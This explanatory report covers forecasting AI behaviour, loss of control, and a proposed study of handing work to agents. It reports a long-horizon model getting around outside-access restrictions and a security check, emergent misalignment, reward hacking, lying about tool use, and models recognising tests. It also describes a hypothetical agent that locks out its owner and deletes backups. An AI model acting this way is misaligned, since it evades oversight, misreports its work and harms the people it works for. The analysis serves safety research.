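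Newer methods are meant to reduce the number of runs needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) collects harmful answers from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, where these answers are common, and then corrects for how much less likely the original model is to give them. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer 10% of the time and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is 0.001%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model itself so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become more accurate.

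### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after real releases. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counted the known kinds to produce the forecast. After the release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in real conversations.

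For GPT-5.4, the researchers made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows five of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
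| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very good. The last was 21 times too low, and it predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. Calculator hacking is when an AI system uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before. Counting smaller changes as well, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

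However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that the forecasts were closer in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed a lot. That is encouraging, but assuming no change is bound to do badly in those cases, and a developer can't know beforehand which they will be.

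The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the real product, such as how tools responded. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 was released, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results used to check the forecasts.

The 3/n bound depends heavily on noticing every case, as the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour shows. With about 700,000 real conversations, the bound would be 0.0004%. But the researchers assumed that the audit might miss anything that occurred fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. They could therefore rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than 0.003% of conversations, a rate about seven times as high.

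Replays can also miss rare disasters. If something happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a method for finding severe cases and estimating how likely they are under a chosen set of prompts. The paper tests the method on cases where a model uses extreme amounts of computing resources.

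Other results from OpenAI suggest that the forecasts would be less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and tested five models. About 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what the model had completed. WildChat is mostly short chats from before people used models this way. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agents' work is less common than in a coding product, so this isn't a direct test of forecasts for coding agents.

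### Results that specialists did not expect

Forecasters can estimate how often a model will lie about its tools because they already know that models do this. But some behaviour is so unfamiliar that nobody thinks to ask about it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, an effect they call emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

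Owain Evans, who worked on the study, says in a 2026 podcast interview (80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*) that his team ran "a little survey" to see whether people could predict the result. The respondents weren't told what the team had found, and they didn't expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* says that the team surveyed experts before publishing, and that their answers showed the result was "highly unexpected".

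This is rare direct evidence about specialists' forecasts, but it covers a result that had already surprised the team. Specialists may predict most training results correctly and still miss this one. To measure how well they predict, researchers would have to ask them for probabilities on the results of many experiments, including some with unremarkable results, and score their answers.

Experiments on weaker models would not have helped a forecaster much. Evans says that weaker models showed much less emergent misalignment after training on the same code. He suggests that a model may need to understand why hiding a security flaw from a naive user is wrong before it generalises from that behaviour. The effect also depended on the details of the training data. It disappeared when the code had no flaws, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for flawed code, for example for a computer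 security class.

Further surprises came after the result was published. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what its models could do without safeguards. He says these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended and did not notice while using them internally. Emergent misalignment was well known by then, so it should have been easier to suspect that training a model to help with harmful requests could have this effect.

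*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of broad test that the survey lacked, although it was given to AI systems rather than people. The test has over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and measured their behaviour with multiple-choice questions. They reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so forecasters had to predict how stronger models would respond to new data.

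Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. An AUC of 0.5 means telling the cases apart no better than chance. The models' training data probably included material on emergent misalignment, which would have given them an advantage over the experts in the 2025 survey. Models that predicted how training would affect them did worse than chance.

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the problem up. An AI system reads the dataset and rates how strongly the data push a model towards the behaviour in question, and how broadly they push it towards misbehaviour in general. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the behaviour emerged in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. This forecaster had an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so always predicting that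 base rate would have scored about 0.172, which gives the forecaster a skill score of about 22%.

The formula relied mostly on the rating of how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A person could make that judgment too, and it would be worth testing whether specialists predict more accurately if they rate the data this way before giving a probability. But even this test covers only 16 kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already knew about.

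### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a failure that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. It monitored how they used the model, and paused access after the failure.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour getting around restrictions on outside access before publishing the results. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and found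 a way past a security check that blocked it.

OpenAI had wrongly assumed that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods would reveal how this one behaved, and that checking each action separately would be enough. When the model tried to get other systems' solutions, each step could look acceptable even though OpenAI would not have approved the result.

Earlier models had encouraged the first assumption because they usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. In the contest, they didn't find a way around the restrictions and gave up on posting to GitHub. An observer might have concluded that models respect such limits, but these models may only have lacked persistence. A forecaster who knew why they stopped would have had reason to worry about a model trained to keep going.

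The attempt to get other systems' solutions also had a precedent. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks, some of which had loopholes, and the model learned to cheat on those tasks. People could therefore have predicted that a persistent model would look for shortcuts, but it would have been much harder to predict which restriction it would get past, and how.

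OpenAI used the failures to write new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and wrote that it had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards in the several weeks since. An upper bound on the rate of such cases can't be calculated without the number of runs in that period.

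This incident, like those in public databases, can't show how often predictions fail, because companies write about the cases that surprised them. OpenAI's post also gives no probability that anyone had assigned to such behaviour beforehand, so there is no forecast to score. The GPT-5.4 replays are better evidence of how well developers predict, because the researchers recorded 20 forecasts before checking the results and published all of them, including the bad ones.

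### When a model recognises a test

People who forecast from tests assume that the model will behave the same way in use, but it may not if it can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the records from six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

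A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In tests for cheating on tasks, it did so in only 1.2% of cases. These figures could be too low, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

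A safety measure can also look more effective than it is if models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that two OpenAI models reasoned about being evaluated more often after training intended to stop them from scheming. The share of cases rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. The models misbehaved less after the training, but Apollo Research warns that this could be partly because they recognised the tests. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

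The 3/n bound is much weaker if an agent can recognise tests. Suppose it passes 10,000 tests, which would normally put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.03%. If it recognises 99% of them and always behaves well when it does, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound is then 3%. Running more tests of the same kind would improve the bound slowly, because 99 out of every 100 would add nothing. A model might also behave worse in a test because it treats the situation as fiction, and then the forecast of bad behaviour would be too high.

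Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Agents' work is harder to replay realistically, because the contents of every file and the response of every tool have to be convincing. Williams and colleagues replayed work that OpenAI's staff had done with a coding agent, using a language model to imitate the tools' responses. They showed another model the real and simulated endings of each run and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. When the model imitating the tools could also use the original run, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would give.

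An office manager who tests her agent on invented customers called "Test User 1" and "Test User 2" gives it a clue that it is being tested. She would learn more by replaying last month's real jobs on a copy of the database, with outgoing emails disabled in a way the agent can't see.

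## Whether control depends on prediction

An office manager may be unable to predict which command her agent will run next, even after replaying last month's jobs. How serious this is depends on whether she needs to predict the agent's actions to stay in control of it.

### Two definitions of loss of control

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that expert assessment, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. In the worst scenarios, regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. By this definition, the manager's agent is under control as long as she or somebody else can stop it.

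*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, the manager can lose control even while the agent obeys every order to stop. If the agent has filled in missing postcodes with plausible made-up ones, she can still switch it off, but she can't get letters to her customers. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example when fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court.

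The broader definition captures slow losses of control better, but it also covers minor ones. Chin and colleagues' examples include an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. They deal with minor losses by asking who has lost control and at what level, and in this case the airline lost control of some of its prices but not of its business.

The most useful test for decisions about handing over work is whether people can still prevent, stop or correct what the system does. Correcting has to include repairing the results, otherwise the test wouldn't cover the invented postcodes.

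### Sudden and gradual loss

People could suddenly lose control to AI systems that outmanoeuvre them, perhaps after a jump in the systems' abilities. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss of control, in which AI replaces people bit by bit in the economy, culture and government without any system trying to seize power. They argue that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because those institutions need people's work. A government has much less reason to care about its workers if its revenue comes from taxes on AI profits rather than income tax. Companies that grow rich from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to resist.

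*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions, with no single agent or defining event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual loss more likely than instant loss, though this is a forecast made without past cases to count. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people would have more time to learn how their agents behave.

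In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure gradual loss. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any single member would stop it from being decisive.

Suppose three managers decide by majority vote which customers to delete. Any two can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. The company then gives two AI agents a vote each. A majority now takes three of five votes, so there are ten minimal coalitions, only one of which is entirely human. In three of the others, one manager and both agents can outvote the other two managers.

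Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. People can also lose influence because they drop out of the decision, or because an AI system chooses which options they see. If the agent offers the managers three ways to delete old customers and never suggests keeping them, the managers may have little say even if they hold every vote. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could in principle be one human dictator, so its membership matters as well as its size.

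Guarding against a sudden loss of control requires estimating the chance of a rare and very harmful action, while guarding against a gradual loss requires forecasting the combined effect of many decisions to delegate. The people who make those decisions usually consider only their own.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about handing over work in stages rests on four premises:

1. To stay in control, people must be able to prevent or correct an agent's unacceptable actions.
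2. When those actions are fast or irreversible, people can do this only by anticipating them.
3. People anticipate an agent's actions less well as they hand over more.
4. People don't notice this, and keep handing over.

Therefore, people can lose control without any single step seeming unsafe.

Suppose the manager loosens her oversight ten times, and after each change she can stop only 90% of the harmful actions she could have stopped before it. No single change looks alarming, but by the end she can stop only about 35% of the harmful actions she could have stopped at the start (0.9¹⁰).

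The first premise is mostly a matter of definition. The second is partly logical, because someone who can't undo an action has to stop it before it happens. How many actions can't be undone, and whether anything besides human foresight can stop them, are empirical questions. The last two premises are empirical. No study has tested the third by following the same people through the stages. The fourth has some indirect support. Kandul and colleagues' participants didn't notice that they predicted the AI pilot less accurately than the human one, and users of coding agents have given the agents more freedom over time.

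The argument also assumes that the agent will sometimes do something unacceptable. The manager is no worse off if she gets worse at predicting which harmless file the agent will read next.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's next move, and he would make the same guess for both. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is very good at chess. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport may not know any of the turns he will make, but can be confident that they will arrive.

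If someone could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, they could play as well as it did by copying those moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves when they built a program that played better than they did. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes how people become less sure of a program's moves and more sure of the game's outcome as the program gets better.

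Arbital's entry also explains why forecasts of single moves can fail to show who will win. Suppose someone gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The forecasts for the next move are identical, but the forecaster should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than anything the forecaster had thought of, while a surprising move by the random program is probably a mistake.

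This is a good objection to the idea that people must predict each action. It also suggests that a manager who hands work to a more capable agent could get worse at predicting the agent's actions but better at predicting the outcomes.

Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves works so well in chess because everyone knows the goal and the moves affect nothing important outside the game. Deep Blue can sacrifice its queen without harming anyone, but an agent can deliver a clean database after emailing 3,000 customers it should not have contacted. A passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport also predicts more than her arrival. She doesn't know where he will turn, but she expects him to stop at red lights and stay off the pavement.

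Knowing the goal is also harder with an agent. Suppose the manager's agent unexpectedly skips 300 foreign addresses. It may have skipped them to keep the data accurate, having noticed that the address-checking service can't read them, or to report the job finished sooner, because they were slow to process. A capable agent could have either goal, so the manager can't be reassured by the surprise unless she knows which one it has.

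### Managers and the experts they can't predict

Companies also control work without foreseeing every action. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that sets routes and pays bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. More control over details can mean less control over results, which the philosopher Di Nucci calls the control paradox. For example, a company that tells its engineers exactly how to solve a difficult problem may never get the best solution.

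These examples show that control at one level doesn't require control at every level below it. The company still depends on predictions about its drivers. It expects them not to steal the trucks, and contracts, the law and their need for wages make this likely. But Chin and colleagues point out that a driver whose bonus depends on scanning parcels at the right address could scan them and then keep them.

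A manager has less basis for predicting what an AI agent will do than what an employee will do. The agent doesn't need wages or fear prison, and her experience with people can mislead her about which tasks will be hard for it. It may also do far more than an employee could before anyone notices a problem. An agent with the wrong permissions can copy the whole customer list in seconds, while a dishonest driver can steal only one truckload at a time.

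Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes a related problem with agents that build or modify other agents. Whoever approves the new agent must approve it without knowing exactly what it will observe or do. The manager has the same problem whenever she accepts an update. She can't review each of the new version's future actions, so she needs some other reason to think they will be acceptable.

### Using limits and checks in place of foresight

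The manager needs to predict much less if she changes what the agent can do. If the agent works on a copy of the database, a bad merge does no lasting harm. She doesn't have to predict a deletion if an automatic check can stop it.

Whether she can wait for a mistake and then correct it depends on time:

time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm becomes permanent

Suppose the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days, somewhere the agent can't reach. The manager has up to 30 days to notice a bad merge and restore the record, even if the agent makes 2,000 merges a minute. An email does permanent harm as soon as it is sent, but if the system holds every email for an hour, she has that hour to cancel it. Speed and irreversibility therefore depend partly on how a company sets up the agent, and the company can often make the second premise apply to fewer actions.

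A thermostat is an extreme case of control by correction. It keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature often and the heating warms the room quickly. Chin and colleagues note that it would fail if it measured the temperature only once a year. Agents can create the same problem by acting faster than people check on them. According to Inside Privacy, the expert assessment warns that agents' autonomy makes it harder to intervene before failures cause harm.

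People still have to predict whether the limits and checks will hold, and they have misjudged this before. Some Claude Code users allowed any Python command in order to run one harmless script, and in July 2026 OpenAI described a model that spent an hour getting around restrictions on outside access.

Still, predicting whether a limit will hold is usually easier than predicting what an agent will do. A manager can find out whether the agent's account can delete backups by logging in with that account and trying. She doesn't need to know the agent's goal or which method it might choose, because a good limit covers all of them.

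Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that, used alone, permissions stop 99% of harmful actions and an automatic check stops 90%. If the check also stops 90% of the actions that get past the permissions, one harmful action in 1,000 gets through. If whatever gets past the permissions also gets past the check, one in 100 does. An agent that looks for ways around obstacles makes the second case more likely, because it doesn't fail at random.

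Safeguards also reduce what the agent can achieve. An agent that can't send emails can't ask customers for their new addresses. The manager will be under pressure to remove limits as the agent becomes more useful, and each time she removes one, she has to rely more on her own predictions of what the agent will do.

### Whether experience can keep up

The third premise could be wrong if people learn to predict an agent while they hand over more. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users, which may be a sign that they have learned to predict it. A manager who has seen her agent struggle with foreign addresses should certainly predict how it will handle them better than she did on the first day.

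Predicting what an agent will do can become harder faster than a user improves at it. If she predicts each step with 98% accuracy and her errors are independent, she gets 78% of 12-step plans completely right. If experience raises her accuracy to 99% but she moves on to 50-step jobs, that share falls to 61%.

Predicting every step correctly is hard, and the chess example shows that she may not need to. Her predictions of outcomes could improve as the agent becomes more reliable, even if its methods become harder to predict. Experience helps least with predicting rare harms, because one person sees too few runs to learn about them. The third premise is therefore plausible for exact actions in long runs, doubtful for outcomes, and hard to test for rare events.

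### Whether people will take permissions back

People sometimes take back tasks they have handed over. One Tesla driver stopped using the car's automation for about a month after it braked sharply, and OpenAI paused access to the model that had got around its restrictions. If people withdraw permissions whenever an agent surprises them, they could correct their mistakes before losing control.

Reacting to surprises works only when people notice them. If a system invents postcodes, for example, nobody may notice for a year. People can also react to the wrong mistakes, as parents did when they stopped using a helpful chatbot because its errors seemed strange.

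In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the US research organisation RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control after losing it gradually. AI systems that held the power would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to do the work, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be difficult. The second and third problems could arise in an ordinary office. A manager can revoke an AI agent's permissions in a minute, but she may have to restore them the next morning if nobody else knows how to clean the database and the invoicing system depends on the agent's nightly run.

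Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. Like the number of interruptions, the override rate can fall just because the agent has improved. It also doesn't reflect options that the agent never shows people. Moon and Boudreaux propose testing more directly whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The manager's company could switch the agent off for a week and see whether the staff can cope without it.

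People may also notice the danger and keep handing over tasks anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that give AI more authority. If the manager spent ten seconds approving each of her 40,000 records, the job would take 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A competitor that lets its agent run alone could finish overnight. She might know exactly what she is giving up and still feel she has no choice. The argument requires only that people keep handing over tasks, whether or not they notice what they are losing, so the fourth premise is stronger than it has to be.

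### Predictable but impossible to stop

Prediction alone doesn't give people control. Chin and colleagues note that people can predict the sunrise, but nobody would say that humanity controls it. They also describe a truck driver whose brakes fail, who may see exactly what is about to happen but be unable to prevent it. If Deep Blue's opponent expected to lose, he too could predict the outcome without being able to prevent it.

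A manager could predict what an AI agent will do without being able to control it. Suppose an agent has changed the passwords on a company's servers and deletes one backup every hour on the hour. The manager can forecast each deletion to the minute, get a perfect Brier score, and work out when the backups will run out, but she can't log in to stop the deletions.

Gradual loss of control could look like this on a larger scale. Every company might correctly predict that people will lose influence if all companies replace their staff with AI, but no company could prevent that just by keeping its own staff. They would need an agreement or a law, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies enriched by AI would use their influence to oppose one.

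### Which predictions control requires

People need to foresee an agent's exact action only if it could be unacceptable, they couldn't undo it in time, and no limit or check would reliably stop it. Otherwise, they can leave the method to the agent, as a manager would with an expert.

She still needs to predict the worst thing the agent could do with its current permissions before anyone could stop it, and roughly how likely that is. Such an event would be rare, and her forecast has to cover the safeguards as well as the agent. Fifty nights without a problem are weak evidence about rare events, so she may have to rely on the vendor's tests and on permissions she can check herself.

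The manager also has to predict what will happen when she intervenes. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Conant and Ashby, which they take to mean that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to influence. A thermostat can work without a weather forecast, but not if turning on the heating might cool the room. The manager most needs to predict whether the agent will stop when she tells it to, whether it will leave the database half changed, and whether it will look for another way to do the task if she blocks the first.

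These are counterfactual predictions, which Hong and Roth's participants made badly when the conditions in a question changed. Those participants couldn't run the model to find out, but the manager can start a real job on a copy of the database, press stop halfway through, and see what the agent does. She should repeat this after each update and at different points in the job, because an agent that stops while reading records may not stop halfway through a merge.

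## A study of staged handover and what its results would mean

The office manager can test in an afternoon how her agent responds to an order to stop. It would take a much larger study to learn whether people like her get worse at predicting an agent after weeks of letting it run alone. Nobody seems to have run one, so the following design is a proposal, combining methods that researchers have so far used separately.

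### Three groups and the same recorded runs

Researchers would recruit office workers and give each the same agent, with the same permissions, for six weeks. The agent would clean customer databases, working only on copies. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The first group would approve or deny every action. The second would approve a plan and then see the result. The third would get only the finished database and a short summary. Nobody could switch groups, because the people who predict the agent best might be the ones who choose to let it run alone.

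In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, later recruits all went into the group that wrote standing rules instead of being randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison with the other groups. Seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day went beyond the assigned task. People who approved every action blocked about 60% of these, and people with standing rules blocked about 40%, but the two groups felt similarly in control. The result is still a reason to run a longer study, since sessions of about 11 minutes couldn't show whether people's understanding of the agent changes over time.

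Every two weeks, all three groups would forecast the same 20 recorded runs, which none of them had seen. In these runs, the agent would have worked alone on other databases.

Suppose the people who approve plans predict 75% of their own agent's main actions correctly in the first week and only 60% in the sixth. They may have become worse at predicting, or the tasks they gave the agent may have become harder. The shared runs can help separate these explanations because both groups forecast the same runs. If the people who approve plans get 60% right on the shared runs in week six while the people who approve every action get 70%, the agent and the tasks can't explain the gap. If both groups get 70%, as they did at the start, harder tasks probably explain the fall from 75% to 60%.

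To measure change over time, researchers need a new set of runs at each session, since people would remember the old ones. But one set may be harder than another. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people check agent-written code, some of which contained hidden faults. The share of faults that people found and fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The researchers therefore varied which set of tasks came first, and a study of staged handover should do the same.

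The groups will also differ in how well they know the agent's commands. After six weeks, people who approve every action will have read hundreds of them, while people who see only results may have read none. If researchers ask participants to predict exact commands, the second group may do badly just because it doesn't know the notation. All participants should therefore practise reading logs before the first session, and most questions should be about consequences, such as whether the agent will email anyone.

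### Giving the agent more freedom

The first test changes what people do and keeps the agent the same. A second test would vary the agent's freedom. At the lowest setting, the agent follows a written procedure and asks about anything the procedure doesn't cover. At the middle setting, it chooses its own method but can use only listed tools. At the highest setting, it also chooses its tools and decides when to ask for help. Participants would predict what the agent did in recorded runs of the same jobs at all three settings, and they would know the setting for each run.

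*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes a similar way to vary an agent's freedom. Its experiment used five versions of an agent's standing instructions, starting with one that left every decision to the user, and repeated the test twelve times for each part of a supply chain. It measured costs and how much of the demand the supply chain met, so it doesn't show whether people could predict what the agent would do.

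An agent told to act freely may not behave any differently. Researchers should run each job about a dozen times at each setting and check whether the agent's actions vary more at settings that allow more freedom. If its actions do vary more, even an ideal forecaster would score lower at those settings, so researchers should measure how far participants fall short of the best score possible given the variation between runs.

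Only the two tests together would show whether the danger comes from giving the agent more freedom and reducing oversight at the same time, as people often do. That would be the case if people who get only results predicted the agent as well as everyone else when it follows a procedure, but much worse when it chooses its own methods.

### What people forecast before each run

Before each run, participants would read the request, the agent's permissions and the freedom setting. They would then answer four questions:

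| Question | Example of an answer | What researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agent succeed? | 85% chance that it removes every duplicate without losing a customer | The finished database |
| What will it do? | 60% that it skips records with no phone number, 30% that it matches them by address, 10% that it asks | The log |
| Will it do anything on the list of violations? | 2% chance that it emails a customer | The log and outgoing messages |
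| How confident are you in your forecast of what it will do? | 60% sure that the first choice is right | How often first choices given 60% are right |

After each set of 20, participants would also guess how many of their first choices were right.

The complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected can supply the list of violations. The broad types of failure include departing from instructions or plans, wasting resources, exceeding authority, misreporting work and breaking social norms. For the database, the corresponding violations could be skipping an agreed check, spending more than $20 on outside services, deleting a customer with a current contract, falsely claiming to have checked an address, and sending a customer a rude email. Participants should also estimate the probability of harm that isn't on the list. People who haven't seen the forecasts would decide afterwards whether any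 such harm occurred.

For some of the runs, participants could watch the first half and then forecast the rest. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) used this kind of test, asking people to read the early steps of an agent's work, each of which looked acceptable, and judge whether the sequence would end in something unethical. They scored 0.907 on F1, which here combines the share of unethical sequences they caught with the share of their warnings that were right. Calling every sequence unethical would score 0.667 on the full set. This suggests people can predict some harm before it happens. But a language model wrote the sequences, half of them ended unethically, and the researchers excluded people who scored below 0.3. The new study should use real runs and keep everyone's results.

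Asking people for forecasts may also make them watch the agent more closely. To check this, the researchers could ask a quarter of each group for forecasts only at the beginning and end of the six weeks. If these people score lower at the end than the rest of their group, the extra questions probably helped the others learn.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Participants should earn a bonus based on their Brier score, so they do best by stating the probabilities they believe. Kandul and colleagues paid a fixed amount for each correct guess about a landing, which can't show how sure people are.

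Researchers should pay only for forecasts of the recorded runs. If participants also earned money for predicting their own agent, someone who forecast a failure could deny a few necessary actions and make the forecast come true.

Payment will do little to improve forecasts of rare events. Someone who believes that a violation has a 0.1% chance but answers 0% loses, on average, one millionth of the bonus, which is too little to make most people think hard. Researchers could instead ask how many times the violation would happen in 10,000 runs, and offer a separate prize for answers close to the measured rate.

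### Three forecasts for comparison

The simplest comparison is a base-rate forecast. If the agent succeeded at 80% of earlier jobs and usually skipped records with no phone number, the forecast would be an 80% chance of success for every job and a skip for every record with no phone number. Researchers should calculate these figures from runs made before the study, so that participants could have made the same forecast.

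For the second comparison, participants would forecast how a trained temporary human worker handled similar jobs, much as Kandul and colleagues compared a human pilot with an AI one. Nobody in the study supervises this worker, so no group has a special chance to learn the worker's habits. If people who see only results become worse at predicting both the worker and the agent, they have probably lost some of their knowledge of database work. If they become worse only at predicting the agent, they have more likely lost touch with how the agent works.

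The third comparison is with an AI predictor that gets the same information as the participants. If it predicts much better than they do, the information was enough to support better predictions. But researchers can't assume that an AI predictor is good. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to forecast whether agents built on the same models would complete 100 coding tasks. Before the work began, the models' AUCs were between 0.53 and 0.64, not much better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average 99% chance of success, while the agent succeeded at 22% of the tasks. Seeing the finished code didn't clearly improve the models' forecasts.

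These models are no longer the most capable, but overconfidence hasn't disappeared. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that every model in its test overestimated its own success on jobs done by typing commands. On one set of tasks, the overestimate ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Researchers should therefore correct the AI predictor's probabilities using earlier runs. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, such a correction almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error. The correction doesn't improve discrimination, however, so researchers should report discrimination separately.

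### Changing the agent without warning

Partway through the study, the researchers would replace the agent with a version that makes fewer mistakes overall but some new ones. It might handle foreign addresses well but start merging married couples. Participants would know from the consent form that the agent could change, but not when.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tried this in a game with 150 rounds. Players decided whether to accept an AI system's advice about whether an object was defective or pay to find the answer themselves. After 75 rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the new version made no new kinds of mistake. If it did, they did worse than players who kept the less accurate version, because they had to relearn when to trust the system.

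Bansal and colleagues also propose a way to measure how disruptive an update is:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

In one of their tests, on predicting deaths in hospital, a model trained on more data was more accurate than the old one but had a compatibility score of only 40%, meaning it got wrong 60% of the cases that the old model had got right. Researchers should report the compatibility score for the two versions of the database agent, since people will take longer to recover from a bigger change.

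The update should come in week three for some participants and in week four or five for others, chosen at random, so that researchers can separate its effect from that of spending more time with the agent. After the update, participants would forecast recorded runs of the new version. They would also supervise the agent on their own jobs, and the researchers would count how many jobs it took before participants predicted the changed cases as well as they had before the update.

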